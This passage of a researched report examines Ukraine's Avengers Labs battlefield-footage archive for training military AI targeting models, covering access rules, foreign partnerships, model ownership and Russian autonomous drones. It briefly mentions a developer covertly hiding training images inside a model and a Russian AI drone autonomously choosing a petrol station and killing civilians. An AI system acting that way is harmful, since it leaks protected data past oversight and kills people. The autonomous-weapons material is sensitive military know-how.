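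Myronenko's statement would also cover area searches if the mission rules always required the drone to wait for an operator's approval, but the ministry has not published those rules. A drone that has to wait needs a working radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones more autonomy. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, though she reported that people still made the decisions to attack.

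The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That limit would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, because the bus may be back in civilian use by the afternoon and software that recognises its shape cannot tell the difference. Under these proposals, Ukraine could send a drone to search for tanks or air defence systems, subject to limits on place and time, but not for infantry, which are among the targets labelled in the Avengers dataset. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

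*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the 128 countries that belong to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

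## Who may use the data and whether it gives a lasting advantage

Ukraine has rules on who may train targeting software on its Defence Ministry's footage. The cabinet adopted them in Resolution No. 310 on 12 March 2026, and Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko presented them that day as an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Hunder reported that foreign governments and companies had been asking for access.

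### Resolution No. 310

*Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of the new rules by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, lists the businesses that may apply. They include suppliers to the ministry's procurement agency, contractors on state defence orders, enterprises the state considers critical to the armed forces, and companies on an official register of bidders. A start-up with no defence contract would probably have to get onto the register first. Applicants send the ministry a letter in any form, with proof that they qualify, and the ministry has 30 days to review it.

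Ukraine's Ministry of Defence turns away companies that have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses there, are under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or operate in occupied territory.

Foreign defence authorities can join under a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, countries with serious gaps in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, countries under EU restrictions on arms transfers, and offshore zones on a cabinet list. Asters' summary includes no separate test of how a country would use the resulting weapons, although EU arms embargoes often reflect a government's conduct.

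Each participant signs a licence that sets the territory and period of use, the confidentiality terms, the penalties for breaches and whether subcontractors may take part. No licence gives exclusive use of the data. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, but the resolution allows a fee for foreigners.

By late September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and three of the resulting products were in use at the front, according to a ministry announcement reported by the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение in *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs*. The ministry had announced access for Ukrainian firms only seven weeks earlier, so the three products were probably existing systems that their makers retrained.

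### Training inside the ministry's platform

The resolution forbids any direct access that would let a participant extract, copy, transfer or publish the ministry's material. Companies send their training code to the platform and work with the resulting model. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself".

"Walrus", the National Guard drone developer, told Euromaidan Press that training images can reveal where units operate, what tactics they use and how they choose targets. The arrangement guards against this, and the ministry anonymises the footage and delays its release for the same reason. Its announcements do not give the length of the delay. A week would do developers little harm, but six months would leave them without pictures of Russia's newest drones.

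Working this way also makes a model's errors harder to diagnose. If a model keeps labelling haystacks as tanks, its developer would normally look through the frames it got wrong. Without access to the footage, the developer has to guess at the cause from test scores, unless the ministry supplies sample images.

Locking the archive also does not protect everything a model learns from it. Researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes recover pieces of training data from a finished model, and a dishonest developer could write code that hides images in the model. To prevent this, the ministry would have to inspect the incoming code and the outgoing model. UNITED24 Media reported that the platform follows the security guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but acknowledged that this does not rule out a breach. Russia can also capture a drone that carries a model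 and study how the software behaves.

### Who owns a trained model

Public accounts do not make clear who owns a model that a company trains on frames from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) says that Denmark may train its "own models" and use the results to develop defence products. That wording does not show whether Denmark may sell the models or whether Ukraine may use them too.

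Ukraine's government approved a policy on intellectual property in the defence industry in April 2026. It calls for contracts to state who owns the results of development, Asters wrote, but it mainly concerns technology that the public sector creates or buys. A model that a private company trains on state data at its own expense does not clearly belong to either group.

The rules of the competition through which British companies apply include a clause of a few lines on who will own what machines learn from the war, according to *Ukraine* (Denariez, 2026), an article on the economics of defence. Neither government's announcement of the partnership mentions ownership.

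A company that fully owns its model might still not be free to sell it. Resolution No. 310 classifies AI models developed under the project as military goods, and Asters concluded that transfers abroad remain subject to Ukrainian export control. A British company that wanted to sell its model to a third country might therefore need permission from both the Ukrainian and British governments. It is also unclear whether a company must stop using a model when its licence expires.

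### Germany, Britain and Denmark

Ukraine announced the first of these partnerships, with Germany, in April 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said partners would receive data from "DELTA and other digital systems" (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The reported terms do not mention Avengers Labs, and it is unclear whether German developers receive footage or must train their models on a Ukrainian platform.

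According to Livingstone, Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to the system on which Ukraine trains its models, but Ukraine had shared training data with allies before. Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, made a broader claim when he called the British deal "world-first access to real battlefield data".

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed the British agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. Three days later, a defence source said Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

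On 25 September the British Ministry of Defence opened a competition. Livingstone wrote that it was inviting up to a dozen companies to submit proposals, but according to the Ukrainian announcement, up to twelve can win. The first competition is for models that keep drones working when they have little contact with people or satellite navigation. The wider priority is swarms, groups of drones that cooperate to find threats and targets. A British task force for rapid AI delivery runs the selection, and proposals must meet both countries' requirements. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the winners get access to the data only after Ukraine completes its export-control checks.

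Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced on 18 November that it had signed two documents with Denmark. Evgeniy Khmara, Fedorov's successor, and his Danish counterpart, Jeppe Bruus, signed a letter of intent on AI and data that provides for joint projects and a working group. The ministry and the Danish Defence AI Centre, part of Denmark's Defence Command, signed an agreement that gives Denmark access to Avengers Labs. Danish companies and research institutes may join later.

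The United States had no comparable agreement in late August. DroneXL reported that a July statement of intent covered testing Ukrainian drones in America and eventually producing them jointly, but not access to Ukraine's archives.

### What Ukraine receives

Britain has promised Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, and the two countries plan a joint group of engineers, academics and military specialists. One early project explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Denmark offers shared expertise and joint development. The announcements mention no fee for either country and do not commit Britain or Denmark to give Ukraine the models their developers train. Such a commitment could be worth more to Ukraine than general promises of expertise.

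Some reports describe a more valuable exchange, in which Britain gives Ukraine missile information in return for data. Britain has allowed the missile-maker MBDA to release classified information on British components of SCALP, a long-range cruise missile, so that Ukraine can assemble it. Haye Kesteloo of DroneXL wrote that Britain was "paying" with this information, and Defense Magazine's *Ukraine Exchanges Data for British Missiles and Technology* (2026) also calls the deal an exchange in its title.

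The UK government does not describe the missile information as payment for the data. It says only that the AI deal "comes after" Burnham's announcement about the missile, and lists the universities and companies as what Ukraine gets "in return". The two decisions came close together and may well have been part of one negotiation, but governments often settle several matters at one meeting. When Denmark joined Avengers Labs, Khmara and Bruus also discussed faster deliveries of air defence equipment, which does not mean the equipment was given in exchange for access. Without a document that links the missile information to the data, calling it payment is an interpretation.

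### From the front line to British bases

The first technology due from the British partnership will guard military bases in Britain. Sintela, a company in Bristol, turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. Footsteps and vehicles shake the ground, which slightly changes the light travelling through the cable, and software identifies the cause. The UK government said in August that the system would protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". It named airports, prisons, railways and energy plants as possible later sites.

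It is unclear how Ukraine's data help Sintela, because Avengers Labs mainly holds images and a buried cable registers vibration. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine also collects large amounts of data from acoustic sensors. These would be closer to what Sintela needs, but the British statement does not specify which data the company uses.

Whatever the data are, their use has moved far from its original purpose. Ukrainian soldiers gathered them to find an invading army, and in Britain they will help to detect protesters, who may be trespassing but are not military targets. The cable cannot distinguish a demonstrator from a spy, so guards will still have to find out who is there. Still, an ordinary security camera also detects protesters, and protecting a base is a military use, which Resolution No. 310 allows. A prison or a railway would be much harder to fit under a project for military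 goods. Whether Ukraine could object depends on the access agreement, and the British announcement does not describe the agreement's terms on later uses.

### Arguments about the advantage

The data could help Ukraine build better weapons than Russia and give it something to trade with allies who have no such footage. People who praise the archive often do not separate these two advantages.

The best argument for both is that the fighting constantly renews Ukraine's footage. Western developers work with satellite images, film of terrain and mock-up targets, while Ukrainian crews record the equipment that Russia is using now. Deborah Fairlamb, founder of the investment firm Green Flag Ventures, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage lies in this constant updating. She invests in Ukrainian defence technology, so she benefits if others value it highly.

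Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, the volunteer group that started DELTA, spoke of "a universal military dataset" in CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. The ministry says private companies could hardly build a collection of similar size and quality. Prylypko and the ministry both have a stake in the system they are praising.

Two analysts with a less obvious stake in the matter pointed to how Ukraine organises its data. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that DELTA gives Ukraine a single platform from which AI can learn, and that Russia is still trying to build an equivalent. She said Russia had relied heavily on Western servers and now needs its own cloud storage or a partner's. Samuel Bendett, who advises the American research organisation CNA on Russia, described Russia's systems as a "patchwork"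 that mostly serves senior commanders. Russia could catch up on storage if China agreed to provide it.

People who build the software tend to be more cautious. Walrus puts careful labelling ahead of volume. "Jack", another developer for the National Guard, pointed out that finding a distant Shahed is a different problem from following a small quadcopter 200 metres away, and that thermal images at night require different training from daylight video. Developers have reason to stress the difficulty of their work, but plans for the platforms support their point. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, Ukraine was preparing in late November to combine Avengers Labs with Brave1 Dataroom, its collection for detecting enemy drones. This was partly to improve models that find and intercept Shaheds, a task that five million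 battlefield frames evidently did not cover well enough alone.

Brian Streem, chief executive of Vermeer, doubted that engineers could do much with "magical data" unless they knew what problem they were solving. His company makes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images of terrain. That method does not depend on a large archive of images of Russian tanks, so he has a commercial reason to play down the importance of such an archive.

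Models also become outdated as equipment changes, so a partner that trained a model in 2026 would need new footage in 2027. Ukraine's bargaining position therefore depends more on offering continued access to new footage than on its existing archive.

Footage from Ukraine may be less useful elsewhere. A model trained to find vehicles among Ukrainian fields and tree lines could do worse in a snow-covered Finnish forest or a Middle Eastern city. For NATO countries preparing for a war with Russia, the footage would at least show the kinds of vehicles they expect to face, even if the landscape differed. A country with a different opponent would benefit much less and might have to collect most of its own images.

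### Russia's drones

Russia has made more progress than the descriptions of its databases suggest. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), it has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found computers capable of running recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones flew through jamming, selected targets themselves and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Russia kept developing them despite civilian casualties.

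A country can therefore field such weapons without a shared archive like Ukraine's. Russia also has other sources of data. Bondar found that Russia's most successful users of AI are companies that serve both civilian and military customers, because they can draw on larger and more varied datasets and keep retraining their models. Russian crews also film the war. They need images of Ukrainian equipment, which they see every day, so Ukraine's millions of frames of Russian tanks would not help them much.

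Russia may depend more on foreign electronics than on data. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar identified in recovered Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, as did 57 percent of the processors.

None of this shows that the V2U recognises its targets well. DroneXL reported that a Russian AI drone chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as its target by itself in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Poor recognition could explain that strike, but so could a deliberate decision to let the drone attack civilian sites. Bondar's sources were public documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews, including with Ukrainian soldiers. These would not show how often Russian software misses or misidentifies a target. Ukraine's data may still give it more accurate models, though Russia has autonomous drones too.

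### A private American library

Ukraine does not have a monopoly on footage of the war either. Enabled Intelligence opened its own library of labelled drone video from the war to approved users in NATO countries three months after Fedorov said Ukraine's battlefield data could not be found anywhere else. An American developer can therefore apply to a private company for access while the United States has no agreement with Ukraine.

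Resolution No. 310 cannot prevent this kind of competition. Its ban on copying covers the ministry's databases, but individual units, OCHI and social media also have footage of the war. The source of Enabled Intelligence's video is still unknown, and there is no evidence that the company or its suppliers broke any Ukrainian rule.

The commercial library weakens Ukraine's bargaining position most with customers who need ordinary examples, such as common tanks and trucks filmed in daylight. It is a weaker substitute for the ministry's data when developers need recent footage of new Russian weapons, unless the company has a steady supply. The ministry can offer that supply as long as Ukrainian crews are flying against Russian forces. After a ceasefire, the supply would slow sharply, and the existing footage would lose value as Russia replaced or modified the equipment it shows.
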